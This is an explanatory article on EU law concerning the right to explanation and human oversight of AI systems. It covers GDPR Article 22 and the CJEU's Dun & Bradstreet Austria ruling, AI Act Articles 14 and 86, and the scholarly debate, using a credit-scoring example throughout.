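# The Right to Explanation and Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Systems in EU Law

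## The two duties and where EU law sets them out

The right to explanation is a person's legal claim to learn how or why a decision about them was made when an automated system helped make it. Human oversight is the monitoring of a system by people who can understand it, disregard or override its output, or stop it. European Union law contains a version of both. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data and restricts decisions that machines make alone. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and reserves its strictest requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. People often argue for explanation and oversight together on the plausible ground that nobody can supervise a machine without knowing why it does what it does, though this reasoning is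 not explicit in either statute.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. Someone applies to the bank for a €15,000 loan. The system uses two hundred facts about the applicant to estimate an 11 per cent chance of default. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 8 per cent. A loan officer sees the estimate with a red flag beside it, spends three minutes on the file and confirms the refusal.

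Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, meaning the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system, and a bank that builds its own model is both. The loan officer is the overseer, and the applicant is the affected person. The scoring system is high-risk because of its use. Point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Other systems are high-risk under Annex I because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

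These parties need to know different things. The provider needs to know how the model performs across thousands of borrowers and where it fails. The bank needs to know whether the system suits its own customers and how far it can rely on an 11 per cent score. The officer needs to know whether to distrust a particular score, perhaps because the model has treated a year of parental leave as unemployment. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused, whether it had the facts right, and whether there is anything to dispute. Officer and applicant are both concerned with a single case, but the officer has the file and the system's interface and can act before the refusal takes effect, while the applicant has only a letter, after the refusal.

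### Opacity and kinds of explanation

Some scoring systems are easy to explain. The traditional scorecard is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact about the applicant and each b is a weight that the model's builder estimated from past loans. If x₂ is the number of missed payments, two missed payments add 2b₂ to the total for any applicant, whatever their income. Anyone who has the weights can see which facts raised a score.

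Neural networks and models that combine several hundred decision trees have no single weight for missed payments. The effect of a missed payment depends on the other inputs, through thousands or millions of parameters. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, note that deep-learning systems can "automatically learn features from raw data", without an engineer choosing them. The intermediate quantities that such a network computes may not correspond to any concept a loan officer uses. Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because a provider may understand its model well but decline to disclose it. A court can order disclosure, but that does not make a neural network as easy to interpret as a scorecard.

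The Act may cover only some credit scoring systems. In the same guidelines, the European Commission excludes from the definition of an AI system those systems that improve or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", because they do not go beyond basic data processing. The drafting leaves it unclear whether this exclusion applies to an ordinary credit scorecard. If it does, the Act covers opaque scoring systems but not the ones that are easiest to explain.

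The word "transparency" is often used for three different things. In the broad sense, it means openness about a system, such as disclosing that the bank uses one, what it is for and how accurate it was in tests. A system-level explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance which kinds of data it uses and how they tend to move the score. A case-level explanation is an account of why the system gave one particular output, here the 11 per cent. It might list the facts that most affected the output, or it might be a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as a card balance €2,000 lower.

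A bank could publish a great deal about its scoring system without giving the applicant a case-level explanation. A case-level explanation can also be wrong. When a model is opaque, a second program often generates the reasons by approximating the model, so the explanation has to be checked for faithfulness, meaning whether it accurately describes what produced the output or is merely plausible.

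### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a loan is a standard example. A controller (the body that decides why and how to process personal data, here the bank) may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

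Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) do not include an explanation. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, does mention one, and Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to certain information about automated decisions. Scholars have argued at length over whether these passages together create a right to an explanation.

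Article 22 guarantees human intervention in an individual case, typically after the system has made a decision and the person has objected. The article does not require the bank to have anyone monitor the system while it runs.

Article 22 also applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. If the loan officer in the example weighs the file and sometimes departs from the score, the refusal falls outside the article. If the officer confirms whatever the screen shows, the records look the same, but human control is only nominal because the officer formally makes the decision while in practice following the system.

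### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules apply to AI systems and their use. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels ...". The system may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect its physical or digital surroundings. Recital 12 describes this autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission publishes the consolidated text of the Act on its AI Act Service Desk website.

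So autonomy is a matter of degree, and a system needs little independence to have some. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a system as having some autonomy even if a person types in every input, provided the system then produces an output that nobody has specified exactly. The credit-scoring system qualifies even though an officer signs off each refusal. The Commission also observes that a recommendation becomes a decision when it takes effect automatically. A bank can therefore make its lending process more autonomous by removing the officer, without changing the model.

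According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, because it does not change the system's purpose. Under the GDPR, by contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22. A bank that has a conscientious officer decide every refusal may therefore fall outside Article 22, but it remains fully subject to the AI Act's oversight rules.

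Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. "Where applicable", the instructions must also cover the system's technical capability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system can generate explanations therefore has to describe that feature, but Article 13 does not expressly require every high-risk system to have it. The information goes to the bank, as deployer, and not to the applicant.

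Article 14 contains the oversight duty proper. Its first paragraph obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interfaces. The aim, under the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and especially those that survive the Act's other requirements. The fourth paragraph turns this into abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

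- (a) properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. For the loan officer this might mean knowing that the model does badly with self-employed applicants.
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The paragraph singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes credit scoring exactly.
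- (c) correctly interpret the output, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. At the least, the officer should grasp that 11 per cent is an estimate of risk and no verdict on the applicant's honesty. Whether the officer must also be able to find out why the figure is 11 and not 7, the text leaves open.
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
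- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

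Article 14(3) matters most for systems that act with little human involvement. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider either builds these measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to implement. Article 14 therefore sets no single standard of oversight. Measures that suffice for a system that ranks applications for an officer to read may be inadequate for one that refuses applications with no officer present. In its guidelines, the European Commission likewise calls the level of autonomy an important consideration for providers devising oversight measures. However, the Act does not set out a scale of autonomy or specify which measures each level requires.

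The provider can supply the controls, but someone at the bank has to use them. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, the provider is responsible for the basic tools of oversight and the deployer for assigning people to carry it out. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that complies with the governance rules of financial services law is deemed to have met the duty to monitor, but it must still assign competent overseers.

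Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. This limited form of transparency covers the use of the system but not the reasons for a result. Article 86 separately sets out the right to an explanation.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers commonly distinguish two roles for a human overseer. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, like the officer who confirms every refusal. A human on the loop lets the system act by itself but monitors it and can step in. The bank might let the system refuse applicants on its own while a small team watches refusal rates, reviews a sample of files and can switch the system off.

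Article 14 doesn't use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop", but the abilities it lists cover both roles. The power to override an output in a particular situation suits an officer in the loop, while monitoring for anomalies and the stop button suit a team on the loop. The difference is sharper under the GDPR, where a refusal that nobody looks at before it goes out is a solely automated decision, even if a team is watching the system closely from a dashboard.

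Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that having a human in the loop is the stronger safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, collects the evidence in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one study it describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The Article 14 duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is therefore modest, since people who know about the bias can still have it.

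The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one if the overseer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It recommends that deployers presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though it offers this as practical advice and not as a legal interpretation. It also points out that operators with the formal power to override a system might not use it, because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. For example, a loan officer who approves a flagged applicant will have to account for a default, but is unlikely to be asked about a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turned away.

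On-the-loop oversight has its own weakness, because a team that relies on alarms may never receive one. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty in an unusual case and continue anyway, unless its designers have built in a way to defer to a human.

### When the rules apply

Most of these provisions are not yet binding. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The GDPR already applies, and the amendment does not change it.

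The stated reasons for the delay include missing technical standards. Providers that follow a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to comply with the requirement it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Providers still have no harmonised standard that defines effective oversight.

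The amendment did not reword Article 14, but it affects where the article will apply. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model share the exemption. Our software company could put its scoring system on the market in November 2027 and go on selling it, unchanged, to new banks for years. Lenders do refit their models, so whether the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some Annex I products, the Commission may limit requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

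### Does overseeing presuppose explaining?

Article 14 uses the verbs "understand", "monitor", "interpret", "override" and "intervene", but not "explain". One can read the first three as requiring explanation, because an officer who cannot learn why the score is 11 per cent has little basis for overriding it. One can also read them as requiring only good knowledge of the system as a whole, including its error rates, its known weaknesses and a sense of when it is likely to be unreliable. Pressing a stop button requires even less knowledge. The explanation an overseer might need is also not necessarily the one an applicant is entitled to, because they use explanations for different purposes at different times.

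Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's autonomy, but the more a system does without people, the fewer chances anyone has to get an explanation before it acts. This raises the question of whether the duty to oversee presupposes the ability to explain and, if so, what kind of explanation is needed and who should receive it.

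## How scholars argued over a right to explanation in the GDPR

In 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, scholars began to argue about how much it entitles an affected person to know. They disagreed about the meaning of a few words in the regulation, which the EU's highest court did not interpret in detail until 2025.

### The words in dispute

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require a controller that makes the kind of automated decision covered by Article 22 to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell them the significance and the "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from somebody else, and Article 15 whenever the person asks. A loan applicant might find a paragraph about automated scoring in the bank's privacy notice and, after a refusal, send the bank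 an access request under Article 15(1)(h).

The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which lists safeguards similar to those in Article 22(3) but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". This wording clearly concerns a single decision, but recitals give the reasons for a regulation and are not binding by themselves. The binding articles require information about "logic", which could mean the logic of the whole system or of one decision.

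### A right announced, then denied

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Their main concern was discrimination, which they illustrated with a simulated lender. Everyone in their artificial data sets of 500 people had a 95 per cent chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the model's 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance was above 90 per cent. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30 per cent of the population, because the model had fewer examples of them and its estimates were less certain.

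Goodman and Flaxman thought that uncovering effects of this sort would require explanations people can understand. An adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could ask whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. That question is about the system, and the answer is more useful to an auditor than to a single applicant. Goodman and Flaxman noted that Article 22 also requires human intervention, but left the meaning of that requirement outside the scope of their paper.

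Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished system-level from case-level explanations, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a decision, only a system-level explanation is possible, because there are no reasons to give yet. A credit agency can tell people in advance what kinds of data it uses and that lenders rely on its scores. It must wait until after the decision to tell someone their score and how heavily each fact counted.

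The right was popularly understood as a right to have an individual decision explained after it was made, but Wachter and colleagues found no such right in the GDPR's binding text. Article 22(3) does not mention it. Recital 71 does, but the EU court had held in 1989 that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. Articles 13 and 14 require notice when data is collected, before any decision has been made.

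Article 15 was more difficult for them, because people can make an access request after a refusal. Their argument was mostly linguistic. "Envisaged consequences" is about the future, the German version refers to intended effects, and the article repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14, which can only concern the system. They admitted that wording alone did not settle the matter. But most countries had read a similar access right in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, as covering only the general functioning of a system, and they expected Article 15 to be read the same way. They called the remaining right a "right to be informed".

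The drafting history they uncovered bears directly on human oversight. The European Commission's 2012 proposal had no right to explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed a binding article that required a human assessment in significant decisions based on profiling. It also gave people a right to that assessment and to an explanation of the decision that followed. Parliament wanted a person to review the case and then explain the outcome, which made review and explanation parts of one safeguard. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept human intervention in the article but moved the explanation into a recital. The final text of 2016 did the same.

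Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislators had deliberately made the explanation non-binding. If so, the legislators also thought that human intervention was worth guaranteeing without an enforceable explanation. Wachter and colleagues thought the information in Articles 13 to 15 was meant to let people check whether the processing was lawful and seek a remedy. They saw human intervention mainly as a limit on these rights, because even slight human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22.

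### Reading the text by its purpose

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both papers had neglected the most relevant words. In their view, a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whether or not anyone calls it one. They noted that Goodman and Flaxman had first relied on recital 71 and later switched to Articles 13 and 14 without saying how the right would work. They were harsher on Wachter and colleagues, whose title denied a right to explanation although the paper accepted a right to an explanation of the system. They predicted that a company's lawyers would cite the title in the first case on the provision.

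Selbst and Powles proposed a functional test: information is meaningful if it lets someone without technical training do something, such as contest the decision under Article 22(3). At a minimum, people should understand a decision well enough to work out whether they have a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles accepted that explanations may also have value in themselves, as a matter of autonomy, but thought that such a vague interest would lose out to a concrete one such as trade secrecy. They argued that differences between the translations supported a flexible reading. The French text requires "useful" information, while the German word suggests information that tells the reader something.

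They also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the system, together with the applicant's data, already contains the explanation of the case. This works well against the claim that case-level explanations are inherently harder to give, but someone who has all the parameters of a neural network can recompute an applicant's score and may still have no idea why it is low. The GDPR also does not require complete system-level explanations, and a partial one, such as a list of the factors that matter most on average, can mislead an applicant whose case is unusual.

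Selbst and Powles treated human intervention only as one of the safeguards that accompany contestation, and set aside the question of how much human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé addressed that question in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). They argued that a decision can still be "solely" automated when the human involvement is only nominal, so a bank could not avoid the rules by having an officer click a button.

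Malgieri and Comandé used "legibility" to mean transparency combined with comprehensibility. They argued that a person should be able to understand the data and the analysis without help, and that the information should cover how the controller uses an algorithm as well as how it is built. They proposed that controllers test their own systems for legibility, which they thought would also help companies find errors and biases. They accepted that trade secrets could limit access, but held that data protection should generally outweigh them.

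Margot Kaminski, in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), complained that the dispute had obscured the rest of the regulation. She argued that the GDPR does contain a right to explanation, but as part of a wider system of accountability that includes impact assessments, audits and supervision by regulators. In her account, explanation helps individuals use their other rights, while the duties on companies address faults that no individual could detect. Human intervention is one of the individual's procedural protections, along with the right to contest. Kaminski's account fits the simulated lender better than a purely individual right does, because a rejected applicant could not know that the model was less certain about a whole group. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), also doubted that a right to explanation could be a complete remedy.

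### Counterfactual explanations

Some resistance to a right to explanation was practical. Companies did not want to disclose their models, and it was not clear that anyone could explain a neural network to an ordinary applicant. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to avoid both problems. They still denied that the GDPR required explanations, but recommended that controllers give counterfactuals on request for any automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human was partly involved.

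A program finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces the desired score:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data the program searches for, f is the model and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term is large when the altered data miss the target score, and the second is large when they are far from the real data. The program solves for x′, increases λ to give the first term more weight, and repeats this until the score is close enough. It adjusts only x′, leaving fixed the weights that were fitted to data when the model was trained.

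The result depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest this as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each fact, the program divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that fact typically varies between people. A €7,000 change in income therefore counts as small if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most facts unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

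Suppose that a lender uses this formula, with a pass mark of 40:

score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 15 × missed payments

An applicant who earns €28,000 and has missed two payments scores 56 − 30 = 26, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant would have passed with an income of €35,000 (70 − 30 = 40) or with only one missed payment (56 − 15 = 41). If the MAD is €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, the change in income has a distance of 0.7 and the change in missed payments a distance of 1, so the program reports the change in income. If the MAD for income is €5,000, the income distance rises to 1.4 and the program reports the change in missed payments instead. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several.

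If one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake, the applicant can tell from these two sentences that the mistake decided the case, and has a ground for contesting it. If the data are right, the applicant knows how large a pay rise would make it worth applying again, provided the lender has not changed the formula. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

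An overseer learns much less from the counterfactuals. They do not show whether a missed payment should lower the score by 15 points, how often applicants with a score of 26 would in fact have repaid, or whether the formula works badly for people like this applicant. They can also leave out important parts of the formula. If it deducted another 10 points from anyone living in a certain district, and our applicant lived elsewhere, both counterfactuals would be the same, and an officer who read them would not find out about the deduction.

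Counterfactuals sometimes expose a problem. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race. They then asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. For the Black students in their examples, the answer included being white, while for the white students it never involved race. The researchers had to restrict race to the two values in the data, because the search had at first proposed fractions and negative numbers. Even so, they say counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias, and may be insufficient where it matters how the system functions. An overseer's work includes both assessing bias and understanding how a system functions.

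Human intervention enters their argument through the right to contest, since the GDPR does not specify what happens after a person objects. They describe four possibilities:

- A human decides the case afresh and ignores the algorithm.
- A human decides the case but takes the algorithm's assessment into account.
- A human checks the data and the processing, and the algorithm then decides again.
- The algorithm decides again with no human involvement.

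If a human starts afresh, an explanation of the original decision has no practical effect on the outcome. In the other three arrangements, it can help to identify wrong data or a bad inference. But a new decision made by a human is no longer solely automated, so the person loses the Article 22 safeguards against it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that an explanation would help a person contest a decision but was not a legal precondition for doing so. If the legislators had meant it as one, they would have put it in the binding text.

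### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed CK's creditworthiness and found it insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). It had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". This information also seemed inconsistent with the refusal, since the score indicated very good credit.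 The agency disclosed nothing further, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had done enough.

CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted the same. The expert thought the agency should also disclose scores from the same calculation for the six months before and after, so that CK could check all this. The court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

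The CJEU answered that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in their case. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. People must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. So if the Vienna court found that CK's real profile differed from the score the agency had disclosed, the agency would have to explain how it had arrived at that profile.

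A bare formula is not enough, because the GDPR also requires information to be concise and intelligible. For the same reason, the controller cannot just describe every step of the process in detail. It also cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But it left the decision to that court and did not say that such an account would always suffice. With the simple lender above, an applicant who received only "2 × income − 15 × missed payments" could work out the rest, but few credit models are that simple.

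Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of the balancing in advance.

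The CJEU based the right to an explanation on its purpose. When a decision is solely automated, the information is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision effectively, which they could not fully do without first understanding the reasons. The court does not mention human intervention in that passage, although Article 22(3) lists it alongside those two rights. The omission may not mean much, because the court refers to Article 22(3) as a whole a few paragraphs later. Still, the required explanation is for the person who objects. A bank could also show an applicant's explanation to the loan officer, but the judgment does not require this.

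### Who was right?

The judgment vindicated Selbst and Powles most. The CJEU derived the right from the phrase they had emphasised and judged the information by what it lets people do. It also compared the language versions much as they had, treating the different senses of "meaningful" as complementary. Goodman and Flaxman were correct that a right to explanation existed, though nearly all of the legal argument for it came from the court. The court's requirement of intelligibility and its treatment of trade secrets are close to what Malgieri and Comandé had proposed.

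The judgment went against Wachter and colleagues' central claim. The right extends to the result of a decision that the controller has already made, and the court used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, the role they had said recitals should play. The judgment was closer to their view on what controllers must disclose. People have no general right to the algorithm, and the wording "procedure and principles" leaves room for an explanation that is largely about the system. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is more definite, with a headline about how the controller took the decision "in respect of him or her", but the judgment takes precedence over the press release.

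The counterfactual proposal also has a mixed record. The CJEU accepted something very like it as a possible way to comply. But the court now treats understanding the reasons for a decision as necessary for the right to contest it to work fully, which makes it difficult to maintain that explanation is merely helpful.

The judgment concerns decisions that are solely automated. The court had held earlier, in SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, which is how an agency like Dun & Bradstreet comes under the rules. This reasoning does not help an applicant whose file a loan officer has really considered. Oddly, the GDPR therefore gives the clearest right to an explanation where human control is weakest, and a bank can remove that right by providing good human control.

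The right is also hard to enforce. CK's case concerned a phone contract worth €120 a year, but the CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people will pursue a claim like this for so long, which supports Kaminski's view that the individual right must be backed by regulators and internal checks.

### The proposed reform

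The legislation may change before national courts have had much chance to apply the judgment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included a redraft of Article 22. The redraft would state when controllers may make solely automated decisions, instead of setting out a right with exceptions. The permitted grounds would stay the same, but a controller could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. Employing loan officers would no longer count against a bank's claim that its automated refusals were necessary.

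This would not have abolished the right to an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 use Article 22 to identify the decisions they cover, so a rule that made full automation easier to justify might have increased the number of decisions people could ask about, but it would have reduced the number that a human looks at beforehand. The Commission also proposed to let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. A bank might try that argument against a loan applicant who wanted an explanation in order to sue.

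Council drafts of early 2026 removed the new version of Article 22. According to the Council of the EU's press release of 21 October, *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states' governments have agreed their position on simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. The GDPR will change only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt the same text. Until they do, Articles 15 and 22 apply in the wording that the CJEU interpreted in CK's case.

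## The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human made the decision, as long as the human relied on a high-risk system. This closes much of the gap that the GDPR leaves when, for example, a loan officer has genuinely considered a refusal. The bank must explain what part the system played, which it can hardly do without explaining what the officer did.

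### How the right entered the Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no right to explanation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, looks for the reason in the Commission's explanatory memorandum. The Commission expected advance testing, risk management and human oversight to protect people by "minimising the risk of erroneous or biased AI-assisted decisions". It accepted that violations would still occur, but thought transparency and traceability would let people obtain redress, presumably under existing law. The Commission therefore treated human oversight as one reason why affected people did not need a right to explanation.

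The European Parliament disagreed and added a right to explanation (Article 68c) to its version of the Act. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, compares that draft with the final text, which is considerably narrower.

| | Parliament's Article 68c | Final Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any high-risk system | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
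| Adverse impact on | Health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being or other rights deriving from the Act | Health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What to explain | The system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Relation to the GDPR | Independent of GDPR Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 | Applies only to the extent that other EU law does not provide the right |

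Parliament had also tied the explanation to Article 13, which requires providers to make a system's output interpretable. The final text drops the reference, but Hospes and colleagues think the two remain connected in practice, since a bank that cannot interpret a score will struggle to explain it. They disagree with critics who argued that Articles 13 and 14 made the new right largely unnecessary, because neither article obliges a deployer to explain anything to the person affected.

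### Who can ask, and about which decisions

The right applies to a decision that the deployer has taken. The loan example is simple because the bank both runs the scoring system and refuses the loan. It is harder when a credit agency runs the system and sells the score to a phone company, which then turns the customer away. The agency is the deployer, but the phone company made the decision. Hospes and colleagues think the customer can probably claim an explanation from the agency, because a score can itself count as a decision that prepares the final one. That explanation would still be incomplete, because the agency knows how it calculated the score, but only the phone company knows whether an employee considered anything else.

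The right to explanation applies only if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. Recital 171 is narrower, referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output. According to Hospes and colleagues, the commentators Feiler and Forgó take this to exclude decisions that a system only partly prepared. Hospes and colleagues disagree, because a recital cannot override the binding text. They think the output only needs to have had a real influence on the result, even if a human made the whole decision.

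Either reading leads to an odd result if the system estimates only a 3 per cent chance of default but the officer refuses the loan on a hunch. The applicant has no claim under Article 86 because the officer has not relied on the output, and the refusal letter need not disclose this. Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to answer requests for an explanation even in such cases and to say why the article does not apply.

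Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which include those for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. It does not cover AI in medical devices and other products under Annex I. It also excludes point 2 of Annex III, which concerns safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Article 86 does not include a reason for this exclusion, but a plausible one is that these systems control equipment and do not assess individuals, so there is no file of reasons about a particular person. A household that loses power because a system cut supply to its district cannot use Article 86 to ask why, although the operator must still have people oversee the system.

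Article 6(3) exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft's commentary *AI Act: enforced, delayed, and amended* (2026) points out. AlgoSoc warns that these exemptions may be "devils in disguise", because a provider that wrongly claims one also deprives affected people of their explanation. Under the 2026 amendment, the provider must still document its assessment and register the system, though with less information than before. Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk, so a credit-scoring system that does so cannot be exempt.

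The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc interprets this last condition as sparing deployers from explaining trivial uses, such as document indexing. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) emphasises the words "they consider". Hospes and colleagues do too, and conclude that the person's own view matters. This reading suits the purpose of the right better. An applicant who suspects discrimination often needs the explanation to find out whether it occurred, so a bank that demanded proof first would defeat the point of the request.

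It is unclear whether purely financial loss qualifies. Parliament's version included "socio-economic well-being", which would plainly have covered a refused loan, but the legislators removed it. Hospes and colleagues report that commentators disagree, and think the answer probably depends on the type and size of the loss. A refused borrower would be wise to cite a fundamental right, such as non-discrimination. Hospes and colleagues also advise deployers to assume that companies can claim an explanation, but this matters little for credit, because Annex III covers credit scoring only of natural persons.

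### Exceptions and the priority of other EU law

Paragraph 2 allows EU law, or national law that complies with it, to make exceptions. A member state might, for instance, allow its tax investigators to refuse to disclose how they select cases. It probably could not exempt every trade secret, since Hospes and colleagues expect the CJEU's rejection of such a rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to apply to Article 86 as well.

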